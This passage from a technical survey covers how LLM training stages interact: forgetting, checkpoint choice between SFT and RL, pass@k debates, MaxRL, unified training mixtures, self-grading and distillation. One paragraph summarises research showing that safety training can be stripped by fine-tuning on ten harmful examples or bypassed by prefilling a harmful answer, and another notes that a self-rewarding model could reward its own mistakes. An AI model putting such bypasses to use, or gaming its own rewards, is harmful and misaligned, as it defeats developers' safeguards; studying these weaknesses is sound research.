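Watts and colleagues saw the same growing fragility in their 60-million-weight models, but Springer and colleagues did not find overtraining in 7-billion-weight models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The number of tokens may not be the main cause. The learning rate fell throughout the OLMo run, so later checkpoints had also trained at lower rates. Gradient descent tends to move into sharper regions until the curvature reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so halving the rate allows the curvature to double. Rofin and colleagues examined two models, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most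 of pre-training and lowered it at the end. Estimated sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, forgetting after SFT jumped at the same point.

This evidence is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge. Springer's team lowered the learning rate to zero in all of its small models, and those trained longer were still more fragile, which suggests that the learning rate alone does not explain the fragility.

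Yano and colleagues tested the practical consequence by never lowering the learning rate. The table gives the average scores of their constant-rate models relative to the best model with a falling rate.

| Model and training | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens plus 500 billion of mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

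In every row, picking the best base model would have led to a worse finished model, though only by around a point. Microsoft's decision to stop lowering the learning rate at a tenth of its peak suggests that large developers have noticed something similar. Overtraining is a good reason to consider the later stages when choosing the learning rate, but a fairly weak reason to give up stages.

### Choosing the wrong checkpoint

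The same problem arises between SFT and RL, which different teams often handle. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) used more than a million chip-hours to study it in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They produced hundreds of models of up to 12 billion weights by varying the SFT data and the number of passes through it, then trained them with RL and averaged their scores on seven mathematics tests. With Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

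A sensible SFT team might make some of the misleading choices. Eight passes through the same examples gave a better score after SFT than two passes, but a worse one after RL. Training on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly, perhaps because those solutions resembled what the model already wrote, but it left less for RL to improve. With Qwen3 4B, SFT raised the score substantially, but the result after RL got worse the longer SFT went on.

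Kang and colleagues tested two other measures for choosing which model to train with RL. The first is the loss on SFT examples that the model has not trained on, which rises when the model starts to memorise. The second is pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is right, which they estimated from 256 attempts per problem. If c of n attempts are right, pass@k is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to select b items from a. RL needs some successes to reinforce, so solving more problems at least once should matter more than average accuracy. When the team varied the amount of data and the number of passes over it for Llama 3 8B, the ranking by pass@1 had a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking after RL, compared with 0.94 for the loss on unseen examples and 0.95 for pass@64. Pass@1 is therefore informative, but a developer can choose better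 with either of the other measures, using little compute compared with running RL on every candidate.

Coverage does not always work either. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a larger teacher model to prepare Qwen3 8B for the same RL run in two ways. One was SFT on the teacher's solutions, and the other was on-policy distillation, which uses the student's own answers.

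| Preparation | Average of eight tests before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 |
| SFT | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 |

The SFT model scored highest before RL and lowest after it. The unprepared model and the distilled one had almost the same pass@64 before RL, 80.4% and 80.0%, but ended more than seven points apart. Dong and colleagues suspect that the spread of the model's probabilities matters. At words typical of reasoning, SFT had cut the model's uncertainty about the next token to about a quarter of its original level, while distillation had preserved it and brought the alternatives closer to the teacher's. If they are right, SFT had removed much of the variety that RL selects from. The only sure way to test a checkpoint is still to run the next stage.

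A reward model can become outdated in a similar way, since developers usually freeze it while the model it scores keeps improving. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a single 7-billion-parameter model to both answer and grade answers in the same RL run. The model scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval and 35.7 on reasoning, compared with 42.2 and 32.7 when a separate grader was used.

### Behaviour that sits on the surface

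Safety training usually comes late, and early evidence suggested its effects were shallow. In 2023 a team led by Xiangyu Qi removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The following year Qi and others found that safety training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. A model that began by refusing kept refusing, but if someone supplied the first words of a harmful answer, it often continued that answer.

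More recent studies of models' internals after RL found a similar pattern in reasoning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that RL on verifiable rewards leaves the model's internal representations largely unchanged and mostly repurposes features from the base model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that, in arithmetic, RL changed the probabilities of the final output without reshaping the internal signs of a reasoning error. Neither result concerns refusals, so the link to safety is an analogy.

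The mathematics of forgetting does give a reason to take the analogy seriously. A small change to the weights preserves more of the base model, including any behaviour the developer wanted to replace. The low learning rates that protect a model's knowledge of French may equally protect its ability to write a harmful answer. A developer who uses larger steps to suppress the old behaviour more strongly will probably lose more of everything else.

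### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If RL mainly makes new use of what a model already has, it may be unable to teach the model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that the RL of the time taught models nothing new. It compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained with RL on verifiable rewards. For mathematics, the RL started directly from the base model, so SFT could not affect the comparison.

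With one attempt per problem, the RL models did better than the base models, in one case by nearly 30%. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. As with Models A and B earlier, RL had made the model more reliable, but it no longer solved some problems that it had previously solved only occasionally. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already gave reasonable probability to the solutions that the RL models wrote.

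A model given 128 attempts at a problem could guess the right number, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it got right less than 5% of the time. The RL model had one for 23 of 25. On the much harder AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but these samples are too small to settle much. The pattern was similar in programming, where guessing is hardly possible because the code has to pass every test.

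Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the measurements and dispute the conclusion. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, pass@k rises with p at the rate

k · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

which falls almost to nothing as soon as p is more than tiny. Raising p from 0 to 0.1% lifts pass@256 from 0 to 23%. Raising it from 12.5% to 90% changes nothing visible, because pass@256 was already practically 100%. Yet a typical RL run makes eight attempts per problem and learns mostly from problems with at least one success, where p is probably well above that tiny level. Most of the training therefore cannot improve pass@256, but it can still reduce the variety of the model's answers and lower pass@256 on other problems.

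They trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two difficult tests went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Underneath the decline, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, while a larger number went the other way. When the team trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. (Such problems give no signal if developers subtract the average reward. Here a wrong answer had a reward of −1, which can push the model away from it.)

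Other work supports this account of gains hidden by losses. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that learning hard problems can extend what a model solves but makes it forget easy ones. The forgetting outweighs the gain in subjects on which the model has trained heavily, but pass@k can rise on unfamiliar tasks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the base model could solve but the trained model cannot, because a better pass@1 easily hides these losses. There is also some evidence of change inside the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features connected with reasoning that were absent early in RL and clearly present by the end.

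The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a new ability. A model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails 256 times. One that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail all 256 about 77% of the time, so some of Chen's newly solvable problems may be ones the model could already solve, but less often. But Yue and colleagues concede that with enough attempts even random tokens would produce a solution, and a base model that needs a million tries to find an answer is of little practical use. Pass@k measures what a model can do within a fixed number of attempts. New internal features are evidence that the model changed, but not that it solves more problems.

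On balance, Yue and colleagues were right that RL narrowed the models they tested, but their result does not establish a limit on RL in general. The models were small, and their training was modest compared with current RL runs that use more computing power than pre-training. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training and tasks with many turns might change the result. The narrowing seems to come from repeatedly rewarding answers the model already tends to give. If so, moving RL earlier in training would not by itself prevent it.

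### What order is good for

Putting some data last has advantages. Tu and colleagues report that good mathematics and code data works better near the end of pre-training, while the learning rate is falling, than when developers leave it entirely to post-training, where it can damage general ability. They also report that making instructions around 1% of the mid-training examples reduces the need for SFT and makes RL more effective. The usual explanation is that large early steps explore widely and small late steps let the model settle, so the text it sees at the end has a lasting influence. The model probably also retains more from that text because no later text overwrites what it learned.

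It is hard to say how much of this comes from the order, because the developers of OLMo 2 changed the data mixture and the learning rate together, and better text would presumably help at any point. The falling rate may not be necessary. Yano's constant-rate models were also trained on the selected data last, and they performed best after SFT. A developer can therefore use good data late in training without all of the sharpness that comes with a falling rate.

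Tuning seems able to reduce several of these faults. Pass@64 and short trial runs can reduce the errors in choosing a checkpoint, and higher learning rates or sharpness-aware training can make a base model less fragile, at least up to 8 billion weights. Forgetting is more closely tied to training in separate stages. Smaller steps reduce it, but as long as a stage leaves out the earlier data, nothing in its loss protects the abilities that depended on that data. Developers can counter this by adding the old data back, but the more they add, the less separate the stages become. Song and colleagues went further in this direction with a model of 124 million weights, which reached higher accuracy and coverage on reasoning puzzles than staged training with the same total computing power.

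## One training objective for all stages

In October 2026, Song and colleagues proposed unified training, which mixes all the stages and uses one loss throughout. RL is the difficult stage to include because, unlike the others, it has no given answers to imitate. Their method uses the model's own correct answers instead.

### Correct answers as training data

The mathematics comes from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team. It covers tasks where every answer is either right or wrong. Let S(x) be the chance that the model answers prompt x correctly, which is the total probability of all the right answers:

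S(x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over the right answers y

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ordinary RL raises the average of S(x). Tajwar and colleagues raise the average of log S(x) instead. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so

∇log S(x) = ∇S(x) / S(x) = Σ ∇p(y | x) / S(x)

The identity ∇p = p · ∇log p, which also produced the policy gradient, turns this into

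∇log S(x) = Σ [p(y | x) / S(x)] · ∇log p(y | x)

The fraction in brackets is the probability of answer y among the model's correct answers. The whole sum is therefore an average:

∇log S(x) = E[∇log p(y | x)], where y is a correct answer from the model itself

This is the gradient that SFT would follow if those correct answers were its examples. Suppose a problem has two correct answers, which the model gives with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05. S is then 0.2, and the fractions are 0.75 and 0.25. An SFT dataset with three copies of the first answer and one of the second gives the same gradient, apart from details of how the loss averages over tokens. Unlike an ordinary SFT dataset, this one goes out of date because every training step changes the model's probabilities, so the model has to keep generating new answers.

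Methods such as STaR and RAFT fine-tuned models on their own correct answers years before Tajwar and colleagues, who work out exactly which quantity this training increases and how that differs from ordinary RL.

### What the logarithm changes

For a single prompt, ∇log S(x) points in the same direction as the ordinary RL gradient but is longer by a factor of 1/S(x). The two methods therefore differ in how they weight prompts. Raising S from 1% to 2% adds 0.01 to the ordinary objective, while raising it from 50% to 100% adds 0.5. Either change adds 0.69 to log S, so the logarithmic objective gives progress on hard problems much more weight than the ordinary one does.

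Developers have to estimate S from a limited number of rollouts. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to each of two problems and gets four right on the first and one right on the second. The estimated success rates are 1/4 and 1/16. Each right answer gets a weight of 1 divided by that rate, which is 4 for the first problem and 16 for the second, and wrong answers get zero. The average weight over the 16 answers is then 1 for both problems. REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, gives every right answer a weight of 1. The averages are then 0.25 and 0.0625, so the easier problem counts four times as much.

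This equality holds only for problems that the model solves at least once. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has about a 15% chance of producing a right answer in 16 attempts, and the model learns nothing from it the rest of the time. With N rollouts, the method follows on average the first N terms of

∇log S = ∇pass@1 + ½ · ∇pass@2 + ⅓ · ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary RL keeps only the first term. Extra rollouts give it a less noisy estimate of the same gradient. In MaxRL, Tajwar and colleagues' method, extra rollouts also add terms, which puts more weight on rare successes.

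GRPO, a widely used RL method from DeepSeek, may explain part of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found after RL. It divides the rewards for each problem by their standard deviation. For a problem with success rate p, this multiplies the REINFORCE gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)). Problems that the model solves 99% of the time and problems that it solves 1% of the time therefore both count about ten times as much as under REINFORCE. Exact maximum likelihood, which MaxRL approaches as rollouts increase, multiplies the gradient by 1.01 for the easy problems and by 100 for the hard ones. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that GRPO's emphasis on very easy problems contributes to the loss of coverage.

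The researchers compared MaxRL with GRPO by training Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using 16 rollouts per problem and 1,000 updates. GRPO reduced coverage when the models had many attempts at each problem. MaxRL had better coverage than both GRPO and the base model in seven of eight comparisons, with similar or better pass@1. With a perfect checker to select the right answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19 times fewer samples than GRPO. In a maze test with a tiny model, MaxRL with four rollouts per maze beat a variant of REINFORCE with 128 rollouts.

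So some of the narrowing seems to come from the objective developers chose, which is easier to change than RL itself. The evidence so far covers small models and short tasks with right-or-wrong answers. Tajwar and colleagues leave multi-turn tasks, such as software engineering, for later work.

### A mixture of sources

With this result, every stage has the same form, a set of prompts and a set of answers to imitate:

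| Source | Prompts | Answers to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | None | General text |
| Mid-training | None | Selected text |
| SFT | Instructions | Demonstrations |
| RL | Problems | The model's own correct answers |

Let ρₛ(x) be the frequency of prompt x in source s, and μₛ(y | x) the frequency of answer y to that prompt. Let λₛ(t) be the share of source s at training step t, with all the shares adding up to 1. The training data at step t then follow

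qₜ(x, y) = Σₛ λₛ(t) · ρₛ(x) · μₛ(y | x)

and the loss is −E[log p(y | x)] over examples from qₜ. Staged training is the special case where one share is 1 and the rest are 0. With the sources in the order of the table, the shares are (1, 0, 0, 0) during pre-training, (0, 1, 0, 0) during mid-training, and so on. Unified training also allows combinations such as (0.67, 0.33, 0, 0). The developer's problem becomes how the shares should change over time, and a schedule with sharp stages is only one possible answer.

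The software is simple in principle. Each example is a list of tokens with a weight for each token. Every token of plain text gets a weight of 1. In both SFT and RL, prompt tokens get 0. Answer tokens get 1 in SFT, while in RL the tokens of a correct answer get 1 divided by the success rate. One program trains on all of these examples, but another still has to generate answers with a recent copy of the model and add them to the pool, so most of what made Microsoft's RL system complicated remains.

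Some RL methods fit this scheme better than others. REINFORCE fits if the mixture includes more of the prompts the model already solves. Scores between 0 and 1 fit if each possible pass mark is treated as a separate right-or-wrong task, so an answer scoring 0.7 is correct for every pass mark below 0.7. But the safeguards in GRPO and similar methods, such as ignoring some updates when the model has changed too much, may not correspond to imitating any fixed set of answers.

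### The puzzle experiment

Song and colleagues tested the full sequence on a model with 124 million weights, small enough to train from scratch many times. Pre-training used 20 billion tokens of general text. The mid-training corpus contained about 800,000 worked solutions to logic puzzles, totaling 510 million tokens.

In each puzzle, several people live on different floors of a tower. The model gets a list of their best friends and some clues, such as that Zoe lives three floors above Ella, and has to work out where everyone lives. The worked solutions included phrases like "Ava's best friend" and "the person on the highest floor". Phrases that combine the two, such as "the best friend of the person on the highest floor", appeared only during RL. The easier version of the test had eight or nine people per puzzle, as in some of the worked solutions, and ran for 6,000 RL updates. The harder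 version added puzzles with ten or eleven people and ran for 12,000 updates. Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 puzzles.

After pre-training, the staged models trained on the worked solutions for one, two or four passes, and then did RL with MaxRL. Song and colleagues tried two learning rates for each number of passes, making six versions. The unified models trained on the worked solutions during roughly the last fifth of pre-training, when these made up 3% to 33% of the tokens. Each RL update then mixed another 4 to 64 worked solutions with the 512 generated answers.

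The best staged model solved 24.5% of the easier puzzles at the first attempt and 16.9% of the harder ones. The best unified models did better on both, and also on puzzles with 12 people, a size neither method used in training. Up to four passes over the worked solutions during pre-training helped the unified models. For staged models at the higher learning rate, going from two passes to four cut accuracy on the easier puzzles from 24.5% to 15.2%.

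Because mixing in more data takes more computing, Song and colleagues also compared the best result each method reached within a given total computing budget. Unified training was more accurate at the smallest budget and at large ones. At intermediate budgets, staged training was more accurate on both the easier and the harder puzzles. The paper's summary and an appendix based on the same checkpoints report that unified training also had better coverage, measured as pass@16, at small and large budgets. One sentence in the paper says staged training had better coverage, but this is probably an error. On the 12-person puzzles, unified training led on both measures at almost every budget.

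There are two reasons to read the lead cautiously. Song and colleagues picked the best of 25 unified mixtures but the best of only six staged versions, so unified training had more chances of a lucky result. The staged mid-training also used only puzzle solutions, without the usual general text.

The staged models became much worse at predicting general text. After pre-training alone, the loss on unseen general text was 2.537. It stayed between 2.537 and 2.540 in the unified models but rose to 12.36 in the staged model that later did best at puzzles. That is worse than the loss of about 10.8 that would result from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Even the staged model that forgot least had a loss of 4.14, and it averaged 38.5% on five general tests, compared with about 42% for the unified models. The result shows that mixing prevents severe forgetting, but a developer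 could also have prevented much of it by adding general text to an ordinary mid-training stage.

The comparison of checkpoints is more useful to developers who keep the stages. Before RL, the best staged model solved 87% of puzzles that used only familiar phrases, compared with 52% for the best unified model. The staged model was also slightly ahead on puzzles with new combinations, but fell behind after RL. Even among the staged versions, the one with the best pass@1 on new combinations before RL ended with 12.2%, half the accuracy of the eventual winner. Kang and colleagues found the same problem between SFT and RL.

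Song and colleagues also tested whether the single loss matters once the data are mixed. In some runs, they averaged the loss on worked solutions and the loss on generated answers separately, then added the two with a fixed coefficient. These runs often did better on the harder puzzles, while the single loss did best on the easier ones and on the 12-person ones. Because neither approach was consistently better with the same data, most of the benefit seems to come from mixing the data, and the single loss mainly saves the developer from tuning a coefficient.

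### Mixing text into mathematical training

The second experiment was closer to normal practice. A model with 0.76 billion weights went through ordinary pre-training on 355 billion tokens and mid-training on 18 billion, and only the last part of its training was unified. During 12,000 RL updates on about 12,000 mathematics problems, Song and colleagues mixed in text from a corpus of 240 million tokens, including web pages, mathematics and code. The staged model was trained on that corpus first and then with RL alone.

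| Training | Maths pass@1 | Maths pass@32 | Coding pass@1 | Science questions (SciQ) | Change in loss on mid-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.2 | 57.7 | 16.5 | 51.0 | 0 |
| Staged | 24.2 | 68.6 | 20.6 | 53.0 | +0.047 |
| Unified, 0% text | 24.8 | 68.9 | 20.3 | 50.2 | +0.074 |
| Unified, 0.5% text | 24.3 | 68.3 | 16.5 | 62.0 | −0.087 |
| Unified, 2% text | 24.0 | 69.6 | 15.4 | 67.0 | −0.127 |
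| Unified, 5% text | 23.9 | 69.7 | 15.9 | 65.1 | −0.147 |
| Unified, 2% falling to 0% by halfway | 24.8 | 68.5 | 18.9 | 64.3 | −0.063 |

Mixing in text made little difference to the models' performance in mathematics, but it preserved and even improved their knowledge of science. The unified models also had lower loss on mid-training text, which is less surprising because they kept training on that kind of text during RL.

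RL on mathematics alone had raised coding accuracy by about four points, but mixing in as little as 0.5% of text cancelled the gain. Coding coverage was higher with mixing, so the models could still write correct programs but did so less reliably. Surprisingly, removing the three main sources of code from the text raised coding accuracy from 16.5% to 18.7%. Replacing them with tested Python solutions did not help. Stopping the text halfway through training recovered about half of the loss, but training then ended with a long period of pure RL, much like a separate stage.

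Song and colleagues also tried penalising the model for drifting from the starting checkpoint instead of mixing in text. They tested three penalty strengths. The strongest reduced forgetting but made the model much worse at mathematics, and none matched mixing's combination of mathematics and general knowledge. The weaker penalties gave better coding accuracy than mixing, though.

REINFORCE also worked in the mixture. With 2% text, its mathematics pass@1 was 24.8%, compared with 24.0% for MaxRL, and it scored better on SciQ at every setting. MaxRL always had better mathematics coverage. One likely reason is that REINFORCE gives correct answers smaller weights, so the text counts for relatively more in the shared loss.

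Song and colleagues then trained the staged model and four unified ones on a new subject, using the same RL on 20,000 Python problems without any text. The unified models all started with lower coding accuracy than the staged model and finished with higher. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, the 5% model reached 32.7% and the staged model 29.8%. Their coverage with 16 attempts was 58.5% and 52.1%, respectively. The unified models also finished with higher accuracy in a similar test on general questions about physics, business and other subjects. These may be the most promising results, because they suggest that mixing leaves a model better able to learn.

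The unified program took 3.7 seconds per update and the staged one 28.8, but this difference is weak evidence about the effect of mixing. The unified program had 24 chips, while the staged one had 16. It also did not wait for new answers before each update, and developers can run ordinary RL that way too.

Song and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their experiments are small, they found no mixture or schedule that works best everywhere, and they have no scaling laws for choosing one for a large model. They did not study how the learning rate should change with the mixture, and most runs trained on only one kind of RL task at a time. Teaching a finished model a new task still requires a separate stage, as it did in their coding test.

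### Merging only SFT and RL

Other researchers have joined just the last two stages, which requires much less rebuilding. The idea goes back to InstructGPT in 2022. OpenAI found that RL from human preferences made the model worse on some public tests, so it added a pre-training term to the RL objective:

Objective = RL objective + γ · E[log p(text)], where the text comes from the pre-training data

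A larger γ protects more of what the model learned in pre-training. Song and colleagues tested a similar version with two separate losses, which has the same drawback that someone has to choose the coefficient.

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, give a more general account. They start from the objective

J = E[R(x, y)] − μ · KL(demonstrations ‖ model)

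KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(q/p) over the demonstrations, where q is the probability of an answer in the demonstrations and p is its probability under the model. Only log p depends on the model's weights, so the gradient is

∇J = E[R(x, y) · ∇log p(y | x)] + μ · E[∇log p(y | x)]

The first term is the policy gradient, averaged over the model's own answers, and the second is SFT, averaged over the demonstrations.

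Lv and colleagues then show that many training methods use a gradient of the form

mask × advantage × ∇p(y | x) / reference probability

The advantage measures how good an answer is compared with the alternatives. The mask is 0 where an update might make training unstable and 1 elsewhere. For SFT, the advantage is always 1 and the reference probability is the model's own, so the update is ∇p/p, or ∇log p. For GRPO, the reference probability comes from the older copy of the model that generated the answer. Some methods that apply RL to demonstrations set the reference probability to 1 because the probability that the original writer would produce each token is unknown. The update is then p · ∇log p, so a token with a probability of 1% has a hundredth of the influence it would have in SFT. This makes training more stable, but the model learns least from the tokens it gives the lowest probability.

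Lv and colleagues conclude that SFT and RL do not inherently conflict. The algebra is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't establish this conclusion. A weighted sum can combine any two goals, even if their gradients point in opposite directions on a particular prompt.

Their practical method, Hybrid Post-Training, mostly avoids the question by switching between SFT and RL according to how often the model's rollouts succeed. A demonstration can still help with problems that the model always fails. With Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the method scored seven points higher than the best alternative on the 2024 AIME, or about two of the 30 problems. It also had the best coverage with 1,024 attempts. Other methods add the SFT and RL gradients together in fixed or changing proportions, and some researchers have done so long before the end of pre-training.

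### Answering and grading in one run

Lu and colleagues removed a different boundary when they trained one model both to answer and to grade. Their method, URPO, turns three kinds of data into RL tasks. Mathematics and coding problems get verifiable rewards. Human rankings of several answers become grading exercises, in which the model scores the answers and gets a reward for putting them in the right order:

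τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / number of pairs

Four answers make six pairs, so a ranking with one pair reversed gets (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. For open-ended requests, the model writes eight answers, scores them itself, and uses those scores as rewards.

A model that rewards itself could learn to reward its own mistakes. The human rankings seem essential for preventing this. Without them, the model scored 62.4 on RewardBench, a test of graders, not far above the base model's 57.2. With rankings and reasoning problems, it scored 85.2, ahead of the separately trained grader's 83.6. However, that version was not trained on open-ended requests and scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval. The model that scored 44.8 was trained on all three kinds of data.

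A single RL run can replace the training of a reward model, but some staging remains, and the run still depends heavily on the training before it. URPO starts from a finished base model, and for the first 100 steps it leaves out open-ended requests so that the model can learn to grade. When Lu and colleagues started RL from the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, training became unstable and performance collapsed, but it worked with a version that had extensive mid-training on reasoning. When they started from an SFT checkpoint instead of the Qwen base model, URPO's advantage over the separate grader in mathematics nearly disappeared (31.8 compared with 31.6).

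### Distillation and the return of stages

On-policy distillation also combines features of SFT and RL, because the student learns from a teacher but writes the answers itself. The student therefore gets feedback in the situations it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes, which SFT on the teacher's answers may not cover.

There are two common ways to measure the gap between the student's token probabilities and the teacher's:

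Reverse KL = Σ p(student) · log[p(student) / p(teacher)]

Forward KL = Σ p(teacher) · log[p(teacher) / p(student)]

Suppose the teacher gives two tokens a probability of 50% each and the student gives them 99% and 1%. Reverse KL is 0.64 and forward KL is 1.61, because forward KL penalises the student more for giving a low probability to a token that the teacher rates as likely. Apart from a constant, forward KL is also the next-token loss with the teacher's probabilities in place of a single correct token, so distillation with this loss could in principle be another source in a unified mixture.

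Dong and colleagues compared distillation with forward and reverse KL as preparation for RL, using an 8-billion-weight model that handles both images and text. Before RL, the reverse KL model averaged 60.7 over 20 tests, slightly above the forward KL model's 60.2. After RL, the forward KL model led by 64.9 to 63.0. RL from the original model reached 61.7, so adding a stage of forward KL distillation before RL raised the score by about three points. When the teacher wrote the answers instead of the student, the scores after RL fell to 59.2 for forward KL and 61.9 for reverse KL.

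In 2026, many developers merged specialist models by distillation, which adds even more stages to training. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists with 250 billion weights each, covering subjects such as mathematics, search, tool use and safety. The developers trained them separately, then distilled all twelve into one model. The specialists were too large to keep on the chips together, so the system stored their weights in ordinary memory and loaded each specialist when a prompt needed it.

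*Motif 3* (2026) describes the same approach with seven specialist teachers. The student starts as a general SFT model and writes one answer to each prompt, and the teacher for that subject then gives a probability for every token. The developers use no rewards at this stage, so the final model learns from RL only indirectly, by imitating teachers trained with RL.

Simpler ways of combining specialists tend to damage some of their skills. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model made from five specialists, describes a see-saw effect in which improving one subject can make another worse. This can happen when developers average the specialists' weights or fine-tune one model on each subject in turn. Averaging can still provide a good starting point. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), the student begins as a merger of five specialists' weights and then learns from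 each of them through distillation.

Distillation can cause forgetting too, particularly in subjects that no specialist covers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that Nvidia addressed this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier checkpoint of the student as an additional teacher. The checkpoint serves much the same purpose as the old text in unified training, since with either one the loss penalizes the model for losing earlier abilities.

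A typical recipe of this kind now consists of pre-training, mid-training, SFT, several separate RL runs and distillation. It is longer than the sequence that unified training is meant to replace. Developers chose it partly because training one model on many subjects at once creates conflicts between them. The unified experiments hardly tested that problem, because most used only one kind of RL task at a time. To replace the specialist models, a single training mixture would have to improve mathematics, coding, tool use and safety together, without gains in one area causing losses in another.

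## Reinforcement learning before pre-training ends

Even the unified models in Song's experiments did no RL until they had trained on nearly all of their general text. Some researchers start much earlier, taking models partway through pre-training and running ordinary RL on problems with checkable answers. Others turn the pre-training text itself into RL problems by letting the model reason before it predicts what comes next.

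### Ordinary RL on half-trained models

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues at Harvard (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. A common rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per weight, would give only 20 billion tokens for a model of this size. A fifth of the text was mathematics, much more than in a typical web corpus. The team then ran RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL from these checkpoints, each until the scores levelled off.

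The practice problems were school math problems like those in GSM8K, with an average of 23 worked solutions each. SFT normally used one solution per problem, since developers rarely have many. RL used only the final answers. The model wrote 32 attempts at each problem, and a program gave a full reward for a right answer and a tenth of that for the right format.

After 4 billion tokens of pre-training, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone had a higher pass@1 than SFT alone and matched SFT followed by RL, although it used only the model's own attempts. Coverage with 32 attempts was about the same for all three. When SFT used all 23 solutions, however, SFT followed by RL had the best pass@1, and SFT alone had the best coverage. Early RL therefore compares best with SFT when worked solutions are scarce.

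The 18% comes from a favourable run. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, depending only on the random seed (the number that sets a run's chance events), and the main results leave those runs out. In one failed run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, the reward on the training problems rose almost exactly as it did in a successful run, so that measure alone would not have revealed the failure. On unseen problems, the model earned credit only for layout, and its pass@32 on GSM8K got worse. The model may have memorised answers, but the team did not establish the cause.

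RL alone was weaker on MATH, a set of competition problems, where it improved the checkpoints but never matched SFT followed by RL. To find out what would help, Bansal and colleagues trained two more models from scratch. One had 4 billion weights and was trained on the same text. It scored higher before and after RL, but RL raised its scores no more than it had raised the small model's. The other had 1 billion weights and was trained on an extra 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. RL raised this model's scores much more, matching SFT alone and coming closer to SFT followed by RL.

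The extra text included more than a billion tokens of worked solutions to MATH-style problems, which were similar to the test problems, so this model had seen many demonstrations before RL began. In effect, the team had moved part of SFT into pre-training.

### Why some success has to come first

RL can only reinforce right answers that the model already produces. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of a right answer is q¹⁰, which is 0.6% for q = 0.6 and 10.7% for q = 0.8. With 32 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 18% for q = 0.6 and 97% for q = 0.8. A moderate improvement in per-step accuracy, which ordinary pre-training can provide, turns a problem that is nearly useless for RL into one that almost always gives a signal. The change is sharper for longer solutions, which may be one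 reason harder problems need more preparation.

In a separate test with OLMo 2 1B, Bansal and colleagues examined whether making more attempts at each problem would help. They compared 5 attempts per problem with 64, on problems that the model had solved at most 8 times in 64. Both settings ended at about the same accuracy, but 5 attempts required less computing. A likely reason is that spreading the same number of attempts over more problems produces a signal on more of them. If every problem has a success rate of 2%, 64 attempts at one problem have a 73% chance of producing a signal. The same 64 attempts, spread five at a time over about 13 problems, produce a signal on 1.2 problems on average.

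Right answers are not much use either if they come from guessing. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied this by training small models from scratch to multiply 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples showed every intermediate product, and the rest gave only the answer. The model learned the step-by-step method but not how to give the product directly, so its short answers were guesses. Because short answers were more common in training, the model's most likely answer was still no better than chance after about 10 million examples.

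RL from a well-trained checkpoint then solved the task almost at once. Let s be the share of long answers in the model's output. If long answers are always right and short ones are right half the time, the share of long answers among the right ones is

s / (s + (1 − s)/2) = 2s / (1 + s)

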